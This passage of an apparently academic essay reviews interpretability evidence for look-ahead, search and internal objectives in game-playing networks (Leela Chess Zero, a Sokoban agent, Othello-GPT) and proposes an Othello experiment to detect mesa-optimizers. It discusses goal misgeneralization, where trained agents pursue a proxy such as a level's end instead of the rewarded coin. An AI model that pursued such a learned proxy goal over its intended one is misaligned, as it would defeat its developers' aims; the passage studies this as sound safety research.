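Language models provide evidence of a modest kind of planning, which the Othello-GPT experiments could not. A representation of a later word influences the choice of earlier ones, and researchers have confirmed this in several cases by changing the representation. The second claim in the human-modelling hypothesis requires more, because the model would have to favour certain outcomes itself and not only predict which outcomes a writer is heading towards.

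The poems do not show this. The planned word depends on the text so far, and when researchers insert "green", the model usually writes a line that ends in "green". It is also unclear whether the model searches in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and used one of them, which looks a little like comparing options. But none of the studies identifies a procedure that works out several complete lines and scores them. If choosing between candidates does count as search, the simplest reading is that the criterion is how well each word would continue the poem. That criterion is close to the base objective and gives the model no goal beyond the end of the line.

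A model that imitates people with aims will often behave as if it had those aims, so ordinary transcripts cannot show whether it has aims of its own. The difference should appear when the person being imitated would fail or would want something else. A model with its own aim should keep pursuing it there, even if its predictions get worse, while an imitator should fail as the person would. Karvonen's random openings come close to this test, and his network behaved like an imitator. The result covers one aim in one small network, and a larger model trained on more varied data could behave differently.

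One could object that this distinction matters less than it seems. A model that works out what a determined person would do next, and does it, may have the same effects as a model with that person's aim, for as long as it keeps imitating. Hubinger and colleagues' concern about reusing the machinery also remains. Karvonen raised his network's score from 16.7% to 43.2% by changing which players it imitated, without teaching it any chess. The network had already gained the ability to play better from imitation training, and further training that rewards results could draw on that ability.

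## Networks trained to win and the evidence that they look ahead

Unlike Karvonen's chess network, some networks learn from rewards or from the evaluations of a chess engine that searches. Their task includes ranking moves by their consequences, so looking ahead can help them do better in training.

### Strong play without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a transformer can play chess without an added search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates, each from up to 50 milliseconds of search. The team then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict the estimate from the board and the move.

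To play a game, their program runs the network once for each legal move a in position s and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning:

â(s) = argmax over legal moves a of Q̂(s, a).

With the largest network, the program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorized positions cannot explain the result.

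Playing this well does not show that the network searches, since an endgame table also plays well without searching. The network may have learned rules of thumb that approximate the results of Stockfish's search, or it may work through a few lines of play within its 16 layers.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of weights the same. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. A search needs many steps of computation in sequence, so deeper networks should do better if they search internally. They should also do better if they use elaborate heuristics, which need many steps too.

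The program as a whole compares candidate moves by an explicit objective, the predicted chance of winning. But the researchers wrote that comparison themselves, and the network scores each move without access to the other moves' scores. To be a mesa-optimizer, the network would have to learn the comparison during training.

In completely winning positions, the program sometimes switched back and forth between ways to win, and occasionally it drew or lost. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five looked equally good. They fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in completely winning positions. A program can therefore pick excellent moves one at a time without following a plan from one turn to the next.

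### Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine combines a policy network with a tree search, but they removed the search and looked inside the network alone. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that takes in a board and gives every legal move a probability. A slightly smaller network of this kind, playing without search, was rated above 2600 on Lichess.

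This version of Leela learned by predicting the results of an earlier version's searches, not by playing for a reward, so its training favoured winning moves only indirectly. This training could still have produced a mesa-optimizer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that one can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, even for next-word prediction.

Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token with its own activation vector. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about a future move would be stored in the vector for the square where the piece would land.

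The researchers did not expect Leela to look ahead in every position, so they selected positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turns separately. They kept a puzzle only if Leela assigned a probability of at least 50% to every correct move by the player, and a tiny network with 390,000 weights assigned at most 10% to each of them. The tiny network also had to assign at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

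The first experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For each puzzle, the researchers made an altered board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that spoiled the winning move according to Leela but hardly affected the tiny network's output, because a simple heuristic should miss such a change. They then ran Leela on the original board, replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)).

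In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

The information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight move. One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries it there. An attention head gives each pair of squares a weight that controls how much information passes between them, so each head has 4,096 weights. In more than 10% of the puzzles, zeroing the weight between the third and first landing squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5. Zeroing this weight had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

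Other heads seem to compute the effects of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of 360 heads have weights that follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. A rook head can carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack, even before any rook is on h4. In puzzles with longer lines, blocking the information that heads for the relevant piece carried from the third move's landing square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This suggests that Leela has at least part of a transition model.

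They also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. Its form copies the calculation inside an attention head:

Pr(third move lands on y) ∝ exp(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h₁),

where h_y is the vector of activations on square y, h₁ is the vector on the first move's landing square, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. On puzzles held out from its training, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of Leela.

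The 92% applies only to nearly forced lines in puzzles that Leela solves. The probe might also be detecting squares that matter tactically for some other reason. But together with the interventions, the probe result is good evidence that Leela represents a later move and that this representation affects its current one. Finding this in a network that only needed to find legal moves would be surprising, though finding a board model there would not.

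The evidence is strongest for puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles. In the rest, most effects were weaker, and the single attention weight mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. They also point out that the network of Ruoss and colleagues is similar in design and strength, so it may also look ahead internally.

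### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to later moves, using 2,200 puzzles with lines of seven moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, since patching its square had a small effect and a probe predicted it only slightly better than a probe on an untrained network did.

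The results depended heavily on which moves shared a landing square. The head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out mattered most when the first two moves landed on one square and the third on another. It also responded when this pattern occurred later in the line, in which case it carried information back from the fifth move. Cruz interprets this as a general mechanism, but it could also be a tactical template that the network applies at several points. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

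Cruz also tested whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line, using 609 puzzles selected from about 4 million. In each puzzle, Leela gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and each move led to a reply and a follow-up that Leela rated as likely. When Cruz patched the landing square of the third move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more probable. Leela therefore has information about two possible futures at once, and that information affects the probabilities it gives the first moves. The samples are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles for each pattern of squares that Cruz reports.

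This looks like a comparison of candidates, but the comparison may happen only in the last step. If z_A and z_B are the scores that Leela computes for moves A and B, the softmax function gives

q(A) / q(B) = exp(z_A − z_B).

Damaging the information that supports move B lowers its score, z_B, which raises the probability of move A even if nothing earlier in the network relates the two moves. Comparing the moves' scores at the output is not search, just as it is not search when an image classifier compares the scores of its labels.

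Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, provide evidence on how separate the two computations are in BT4, a newer Leela network. They broke its activations into features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they found the 100 features that most influenced its probability. They then divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across the two sets. The average was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17%.

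In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.63%. Removing an early feature in these positions changed later features for the same move by an average of 67.1%, but changed features for the rival move by 1.8%. The network thus appears to score candidate moves in parallel, with little interaction until the end. These scores could still reflect an evaluation of where each move leads, which would make the process more like search than an image classifier is.

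In the position that Lin and colleagues examined most closely, though, BT4 missed a checkmate in one move, which even a very shallow search would find. White can give mate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. One feature behind the queen move tracked the squares that Black's rook defends. It was active on g7 but not on h7, and copying its activation to h7 reduced the probability of the queen move to 9.3%.

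A feature that detects White's pawn on g2 had the opposite effect. When the researchers switched it off, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. They suspect BT4 overestimated the pawn's importance for White's defence. Most of these features describe which pieces currently attack or defend a square, not what will happen later. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would not depend on a pawn that has nothing to do with the mate. This position shows that the network does not reliably search even one move deep, but a single position cannot show how BT4 usually works, and Lin and colleagues report look-ahead in another example.

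### Look-ahead that loses to a habit

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions where Leela's look-ahead works but does not determine the move. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and read a provisional choice of move from each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

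The earlier tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move was still unusually important, and a probe could predict it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In most cases, the right move still ranked first after the last attention operation, so the final feed-forward part of the network must have lowered its rank.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. To test this, they used a measure of threats from an old version of Stockfish to estimate the direction in Leela's activations that makes it favour moves reducing the opponent's threats. Pushing the activations the opposite way in layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change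 solved 519 more but lost 129 that Leela had solved before. Pushing them in random directions helped much less.

Training might have asked for the safe moves, in which case Leela would only have been doing what it had learned to do. The target for each move m is the share of visits it receives in the search,

π(m) = N(m) / Σ N,

where N(m) is the number of times the search explores that move. Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, and the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. Had these positions appeared in training, the loss would have favoured the solution. A preference for safety probably lowers the loss in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is a mistake.

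These puzzles also provide evidence about Leela's objective. Besides the move probabilities, the network has an output that estimates the result of the game. The researchers gave it the position after the correct move and the position after Leela's move, and it rated the first higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. If Leela chose moves by searching for the best position according to this estimate, it would have solved nearly all of them. The estimate is the obvious criterion for an internal search, but it does not determine the choice here, though some other criterion could still guide such a search.

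Lin and colleagues found features in BT4's last layer that are active when the predicted result is very good or very bad. These features concern the current position. To serve as an objective in a search, such a feature would have to respond to the positions that candidate moves lead to and affect which move the network selects.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

A clearer case is an agent that did learn from reward. It plays Sokoban, a simpler game in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. In a typical setup, the agent receives +1 for putting a box on a marked square and +10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for each step.

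Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network, which keeps some of its activations from one step to the next. The network runs its three layers three times before each action. Its designers gave it no search procedure and no model of how actions change the level.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe used only that square's 32 activations in one layer, and did far better than a similar probe given the level itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions form paths that link the boxes to targets. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes change when the first route turns out to be blocked. When the researchers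 made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the predicted paths became more accurate.

To find out whether the agent uses these paths, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long one. If g is the vector of activations on a square and w the probe's vector for the desired answer, the edit is simply

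g′ = g + w.

The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The table compares this intervention with the same edit made with vectors from untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Agent takes longer route | With random vectors | Agent pushes box along longer route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
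| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to Othello-GPT changed its record of the present board, whereas these edits change a path the agent has not yet taken, and the agent then follows the new path over many steps. This is strong evidence that the agent has a plan, although the evidence that it evaluates its plans still came mainly from watching the arrows change.

Having a plan does not require comparing it with others. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. In a network of the same design, the researchers could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they could not find a value for each plan with a probe. Extra time also did not help the network more in levels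 where a standard search algorithm has to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

Several of the same researchers changed their minds after examining the weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, store planned paths. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they did the same to 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the share by 41.3%, and to the 37 non-path channels, which reduced it by 10.5%.

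The weights between these channels extend a path by one square at a time in the direction of movement, so they contain part of a transition model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes for a box remain, their activations suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. The agent therefore learned in training to compare candidate routes.

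### The missing objective

A mesa-optimizer needs both a search and its own objective to guide that search. The table shows what the experiments establish about search and objectives in each network.

| Network | Look-ahead | Comparison of candidates | Internal objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | Not tested | Done by the surrounding program | Not tested |
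| Leela's policy network | Shown in selected puzzles | Partly shown, perhaps only at the output | Not shown |
| Sokoban agent | Shown | Shown for competing routes | Open to dispute |

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and write that their work on the Sokoban agent settles whether "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". They treat the strength of a path's activations as its value. Targets raise this value, obstacles lower it, and the agent follows the stronger path. If any internal quantity that ranks plans counts as an objective, the agent is a mesa-optimizer.

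Their own results also give a reason for doubt. The reward penalizes every step, but the activations on a path do not weaken as the path gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path connects a box to a target sooner and so gets established first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The preference for short routes therefore comes from the timing of the computation, and the agent does not represent short routes as a goal.

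The rest of the objective is also hard to separate from the search. The same weights that build a path also carry the signals that strengthen or erase it, and the network does not seem to have a separate component that could score any proposed plan. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective but do not say how distinct it has to be. Taufeeque and colleagues use a looser description, an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and the agent fits this more easily. The agent is the best candidate for a mesa-optimizer among these networks, but only if path strength counts as an objective.

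If we accept it, the agent is also a mild example of the mismatch that worries safety researchers. Training rewarded the agent for finishing in few steps, but the value inside the network reflects only whether a route works. In ordinary levels, the two nearly always lead to the same choice.

These results don't prove that training on random games explains why nobody has found look-ahead in Othello-GPT. Leela receives the whole board as input and has about four times as many weights, and the Sokoban agent can keep improving a plan from one step to the next. The tests also differed, because researchers working on Othello-GPT edited only the present board and never looked for a future one.

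## A training setup that could have tested for goals and search

A fairer comparison would train the same network on Othello several times, changing only what the training rewards. Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full, but researchers have already built or tried many of its parts.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, came closest to such a test, but with a different task. They trained a transformer to guess a hidden answer after requesting noisy clues that each carried a penalty, in a setting simple enough to calculate the best policy exactly. When they rewarded the final result, the network's choices most resembled those of a planner that considers every later clue. When they rewarded immediate progress, the choices most resembled a rule that looks one step ahead. They then raised the credit an action gets for later progress from none (0) to full (1),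 and the closest match changed from the one-step rule to the planner between 0.5 and 0.7.

### Five networks under the same rules

All five proposed networks would have Othello-GPT's 8 layers and 25 million weights, and would receive only lists of moves.

| Network | What training rewards | Does look-ahead help? | Does it help to rank moves by the final score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Predicting moves drawn evenly from the legal ones | Not for the present move | No |
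| Leaf | Predicting moves in games drawn evenly from all complete games | Yes | No |
| Imitation | Predicting the moves of strong programs | Yes | Yes |
| Winning | Finishing with more discs | Yes | Yes |
| Losing | Finishing with fewer discs | Yes | Yes, in reverse |

The random network repeats the original Othello-GPT and is the control for the other networks. If the leaf network represents future positions and the random network does not, then look-ahead can form without training that favors winning. The imitation network's training also favors ranking moves by where they lead. Comparing it with the winning network separates the effect of predicting a player who tries to win from the effect of being rewarded for winning.

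The winning and losing networks need the same board model and the same forecasts, and only the sign of the reward differs. If both contain a search with a separate objective, most of their internal computation should be similar, but a forecast that makes one network more likely to choose a move should make the other less likely to choose it.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) released the code, data and trained networks from *MetaOthello*, which would save much of the work. They trained each single-game network on 20 million games, and their networks have the same number of layers and vector size as Othello-GPT. Their variants of Othello change the rules or the names of the squares. In one, a move turns over only the outermost two of the discs it outflanks. None changes what the players are trying to achieve, so the other four training conditions would have to be added.

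Their performance measure would need a change too. It is

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U),

where P holds the true probabilities of the next move, Q the network's predictions, and U an even spread over all 65 possible entries (64 squares and a pass). D is the extra loss from using the second set of probabilities when the first is true. Their network for standard Othello scores 0.995. But in the earlier example of leaf sampling, where two legal moves had probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, a predictor that gives each 0.5 already scores 0.96. For the leaf network, U should therefore be an even split over the legal moves only. That predictor then scores 0, and only information about the continuations can raise the score.

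### Keeping the positions alike

Training on strong players' games changes both the boards a network sees and the reason for each move, which is partly why the championship network was hard to interpret. Starting every game with random moves before the players of each condition take over reduces this problem.

Suitable games already exist for the imitation network. Yamana's *Egaroucid Free Training Data* contains 52 million games that open with 8 to 59 random moves, with one million games for each opening length. After the opening, Egaroucid plays against Edax, another strong Othello program. If every game lasts 60 moves, the programs chose about 1.38 billion moves, close to the 1.2 billion in 20 million full-length random games.

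Yamana recommends leaving the positions from the random openings out of the training data. A network that reads only moves still needs the opening to work out the board, so the opening should stay in the input but not count towards the loss. If the opening has N moves, the loss for a game is

−Σ log p(mₜ | m₁, …, mₜ₋₁), summed over t > N.

The random network should use the same openings and ignore the same moves.

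The boards would still drift apart after the opening. A stricter solution for the prediction networks is to give them all the same random games as input and change only the correct answers. At each turn, the imitation network would have to predict the move a strong program would make, even though the transcript continues with a random one. This requires running the program on about a billion positions, but Ruoss and colleagues collected about 15 billion estimates for chess. Sharing whole games would not work for the winning and losing networks, which have to play out their own games and can share only the openings and the test positions.

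Random openings also affect what the imitation network learns about players. Karvonen's chess network played worse after random moves, apparently because bad positions in its data usually belonged to weak players. Egaroucid and Edax use the same search setting in every game, so a strange board is no longer evidence of a weak player. This makes the data better for detecting look-ahead but worse for detecting aims, because a network imitating these programs would choose nearly the same moves as one with the goal of winning.

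The leaf network's games are the hardest to produce because they require counting continuations. Yamana counts about 1.9 trillion possible sequences for the first 15 moves alone in *Egaroucid Technical Explanation*, so nobody could count every continuation from the opening. A program could count them exactly with about ten empty squares left. The comparison between the leaf and random networks could therefore use only games with long random openings.

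The network trained to win should learn from the results of games against itself, without tree search, because a network guided by search would learn to imitate it, as Leela did. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) trained agents without tree search, added it only at test time, and had them play Othello against Edax at various search depths. The proposed experiment would leave out tree search at test time as well.

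The network trained to win could simply learn more slowly, because one result per game is much less information than one correct move per turn. Researchers should therefore compare it with the move-predicting network at equal playing strength as well as after equal numbers of games.

*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) describes useful precautions for this kind of comparison. The researchers saved one untrained network for each random seed, checked that every condition started from the same weights, and confirmed that the untrained copies performed almost identically. They also computed the correct moves from the rules of the game, using code that had no access to the intervention they were testing. In Othello, an exact endgame solver can compute the correct moves independently.

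### An endgame in which the greedy move loses

Suppose two squares are empty, Black has 32 discs and White has 30, and Black can move to either square. Turning over k discs improves a player's lead by 2k + 1, since each turned disc counts twice and the new disc counts once. Move A turns over six discs and move B turns over one.

| Black's move | Discs after the move (Black–White) | Discs White turns over in reply | Final discs | Black's final score |
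|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39–24 | 9 | 30–34 | −4 |
| B | 34–29 | 1 | 33–31 | +2 |

A greedy rule maximizes Black's lead right after the move and chooses A. A two-step search chooses

argmax over a of [ min over r of S(a, r) ],

where S(a, r) is Black's final score after move a and reply r. Here White has only one reply to each move, so the search compares −4 with +2 and chooses B.

A player could choose B without searching. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of people learning from AI coaches, gave its Othello coach instructions to explain corners and the value of leaving the opponent few moves. The instructions also included the advice that flipping the most discs immediately is usually a mistake in the endgame. Someone who turned that advice into a habit of flipping as few discs as possible would also choose B.

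A second position removes the ambiguity. A again turns over six discs and B one, but this time A ends at +2 and B at −4.

| Rule | Original position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Treat legal moves equally | A or B, 50% each | A or B, 50% each |
| Turn over the most discs | A | A |
| Turn over the fewest discs | B | B |
| Search for the highest final score | B | A |
| Search for the lowest final score | A | B |

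The pair of positions separates all five rules, whereas the original position alone could not distinguish the greedy rule from a search that tries to lose.

Wu and colleagues developed this idea into a general test. They used exact search to find situations in which the candidate rules disagree, and fixed that set before they examined the network. They measured the distance between two policies as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities in each situation, averaged over the set. In the Othello example, any two of the five rules are at least 0.5 apart, so a network less than 0.25 from one rule must be closer to it than to any other.

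A test would need thousands of positions and much better rules of thumb. Egaroucid's evaluation function would be a strong rule to include. It adds up learned scores for patterns of discs, especially those at edges and corners, and Yamana reports that evaluations of this type miss the final score by about 3.5 discs on average. A network could apply something similar to the board after each candidate move and play well without considering the opponent's replies. The most useful positions are those where this method fails and a deeper search succeeds. Even in those positions, finding the rule that most closely matches the network's play does not identify the algorithm inside the network, as Wu and colleagues stress.

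### Measuring playing strength exactly

Othello is well suited to measuring playing strength because its endgames can be solved. According to Yamana, a personal computer can solve the last 30 moves in a few seconds to about ten seconds. At ten seconds each, 10,000 test positions would take about 28 hours. Scoring every legal move separately would take longer, since there are about ten per position. The computation needed for exact scores grows quickly for earlier positions, and *Othello is Solved* (2023) reports that some positions with 36 empty squares needed a large amount.

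The measure could be the average number of discs a network gives away. If v(a) is the exact final score after move a, and q(a) the network's probability for the move, the loss in a position is

max v(a) − Σ q(a) · v(a).

In the original endgame above, an even split loses 3 discs, the greedy rule loses 6, and the search for the highest score loses none. Measuring the discs lost is better than counting how often a network agrees with an engine. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) points out that agreement can mislead when several moves are equally good, and that some starting positions allow so few legal moves that overlap with the engine's top choices is almost guaranteed.

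The random network makes a better baseline than an untrained one. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compared a language model before and after reward training on a small board game. After training, 77% of its moves in completed games were optimal. The researchers could not calculate a comparable figure for the model before training, when it forfeited 121 of its 160 games. The random network nearly always plays legal moves, so any difference in strength would come from choosing better among them.

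A weak move is not evidence that a network lacks look-ahead, because a learned habit can override it, as Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela. The tests therefore have to cover the networks' internal computations as well as their moves.

### Separating a forecast from a by-product

Probes could test whether each network represents the final score under best play and the moves a good player would make later. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that a probe can extract a good deal of information even from random features. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows that a trained network may encode information that its task does not require. High accuracy on the winning network therefore means little unless the same probe does clearly worse on the random network.

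The board model already contains a rough disc count, and the player who is ahead often wins, so the probe for the final score should be tested on positions in which the current count does not predict the result. The probe for future moves should have the same target for every network, such as where the solver would play two turns later, because a random player's actual next move would be unpredictable even for a perfect planner.

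*Excess Separability* (2026), summarizing earlier work on linear probes, notes that when such a probe fails, the failure shows only that a linear probe cannot read the property at the chosen point in the network.

Interventions can then test whether the network uses what the probes find. Suppose that in the original endgame, White's reply to A turns over nine discs, and six of those depend on one white disc. If that disc is changed to black in the network's board model, White's reply would turn over only three. If Black's two moves stay legal and turn over as many discs as before, A now ends at +10 and B at +4. The random network should still give each move a probability of about 0.5, but a network that searches for the highest score should switch from B to A.

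A network with good rules of thumb might switch too, because the disc is part of a pattern on the present board. A more specific edit would change only the representation of White's reply to A. If the network then chooses A, its choice depends on a forecast. The same edit in the random network should not affect the relative probabilities of legal moves, even if pre-caching has produced a forecast in that network. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. This edit tests the third requirement, and changing the predicted result of a reply would test the second.

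Edits can also damage a network. Nainani and colleagues use a separate verdict, "can't say", for cases such as when an edit makes a language model write nonsense. In Othello, the obvious sign of damage would be a sudden increase in illegal moves.

Another control is to train each network without pre-caching. Any forecast still found in the network is then more likely to be used for predicting the current move. But when Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello network this way, training was much less stable, performance was worse and the board model was much weaker. If look-ahead disappeared in such a network, the weak board model could be the reason.

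### Corners against discs

Finding search in a network would not show what goal the search serves. Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example suggests a way to identify the goal by training a network where two goals lead to the same actions, then testing it where they conflict.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which goals agents had learned in simple video games. During training, one agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Another agent had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

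In Othello, the two aims could be holding the most corners and having the most discs. The winning network would learn only from games in which the player with more discs also held more corners, so both aims would earn the same reward. The filter would have to be strict, because Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

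The test positions should not offer an immediate corner, because a habit of taking open corners could then be mistaken for a goal. Suppose that, with good play afterwards, move X leads to three corners and a disc difference of −6, Y leads to one corner and +4, and Z leads to no corners and −20. A network that consistently chooses moves like X is looking ahead to corners, one that consistently chooses moves like Y is looking ahead to the disc difference, and one that often chooses moves like Z is playing badly.

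*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) includes this check on ability in its definition. A system has learned the wrong goal only if it could still achieve the intended one in the new situation. A little further training could show whether a network that prefers X can find Y. The definition covers any kind of learning, so the same test could apply to the imitation network after training on Egaroucid games filtered in the same way.

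*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests another way to distinguish a wrong goal from poor play. If a system plans with a model of its environment, a better model should reduce its mistakes but can also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. As forecasts improve, a network that chooses X because it forecasts badly should move towards Y, while a network that searches for corners should find moves like X more reliably.

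All of this concerns the behavioural objective. To find a mesa-objective, the researchers would have to locate the network's representation of how many corners or discs each candidate move leads to, and change it. If raising the forecast number of corners for Y makes the network choose Y, and raising the forecast number of discs does not, then the network chooses moves by corners.

### A search whose aim can change

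A network might search without having a fixed aim. It could work out where each move leads and then pick the move that the players in the transcript seem likely to make. Training another network on a mixture of games, some between players trying to win and others between players trying to lose, could test this. The first few moves after the random opening would indicate which kind of game it is.

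Chawla and colleagues did something similar with rules instead of aims. They trained a network on a mixture of standard Othello and the variant in which only the outermost two outflanked discs turn over. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network used largely the same board representation for both games, and a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers determined which rules applied. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, 48% went to moves from standard Othello. Steering the circuit raised that share to 68% or lowered it to 1%.

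If a similar switch turned a search for high scores into a search for low ones, that would be strong evidence that the search and its objective are separate parts. The table lists what four kinds of network should do in the main tests.

| Test | Legality predictor | Set of heuristics | Searcher without a fixed aim | Mesa-optimizer with a fixed aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgames in which rules of thumb fail | Treats legal moves equally | Chooses the wrong move | Finds the move that suits the apparent players | Finds the move that suits its own aim |
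| Editing the forecast of a reply | No change in preference | Little or no change | Changes its move | Changes its move |
| Corners against discs, with no corner open | Treats legal moves equally | No consistent aim | Depends on whom it is predicting | Consistently favours one aim |
| Players who try to lose instead of win | No change in preference | May switch habits | Searches for the opposite result | Keeps its aim |

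These are idealized types, and a trained network could mix them. The boundary between the last two also depends on how "mesa-optimizer" is defined. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a searcher that explicitly represents its current aim might count as one, even though that aim changes from game to game.

### When the training data contain the search

In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, rather than transformers, to search in Othello by showing them searches written out in text. They trained versions with 9 million and 26 million weights on 6 million examples. Each example gives a board, the player to move, and limits on the depth and width of the search. It then lists the legal moves with scores from Egaroucid, followed by the search, the chosen move, and the resulting board.

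The written procedure is alpha-beta search, which finds the same result as a full two-player search but skips branches that can't affect it. In one example, the player considers H1 and B2. The better of the opponent's two candidate replies leaves the player at +1 after H1 and at −8 after B2, so the search chooses H1.

During training, the networks first learned the format, then learned to track the board, and got better at scoring moves throughout. They won more games against a baseline that did not search when given larger search limits. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a related method that trains a language model on search trees up to three moves deep, written as text.

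These results show that a network can learn to carry out a search and benefit from it. They do not show that rewarding wins would produce search, because the examples by Peng and colleagues supplied both the procedure and the scores it compares. The network also searches in the text it writes, where anyone can read it, whereas the proposed experiment would test for search in the activations behind a single move.

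A network known to search could still help calibrate the tests. Wu and colleagues trained transformers to copy an exact planner's choices and proved that there are weights that implement a wide class of such procedures. Researchers could build a small transformer that performs the two-step endgame search and check whether their probes and edits detect it.

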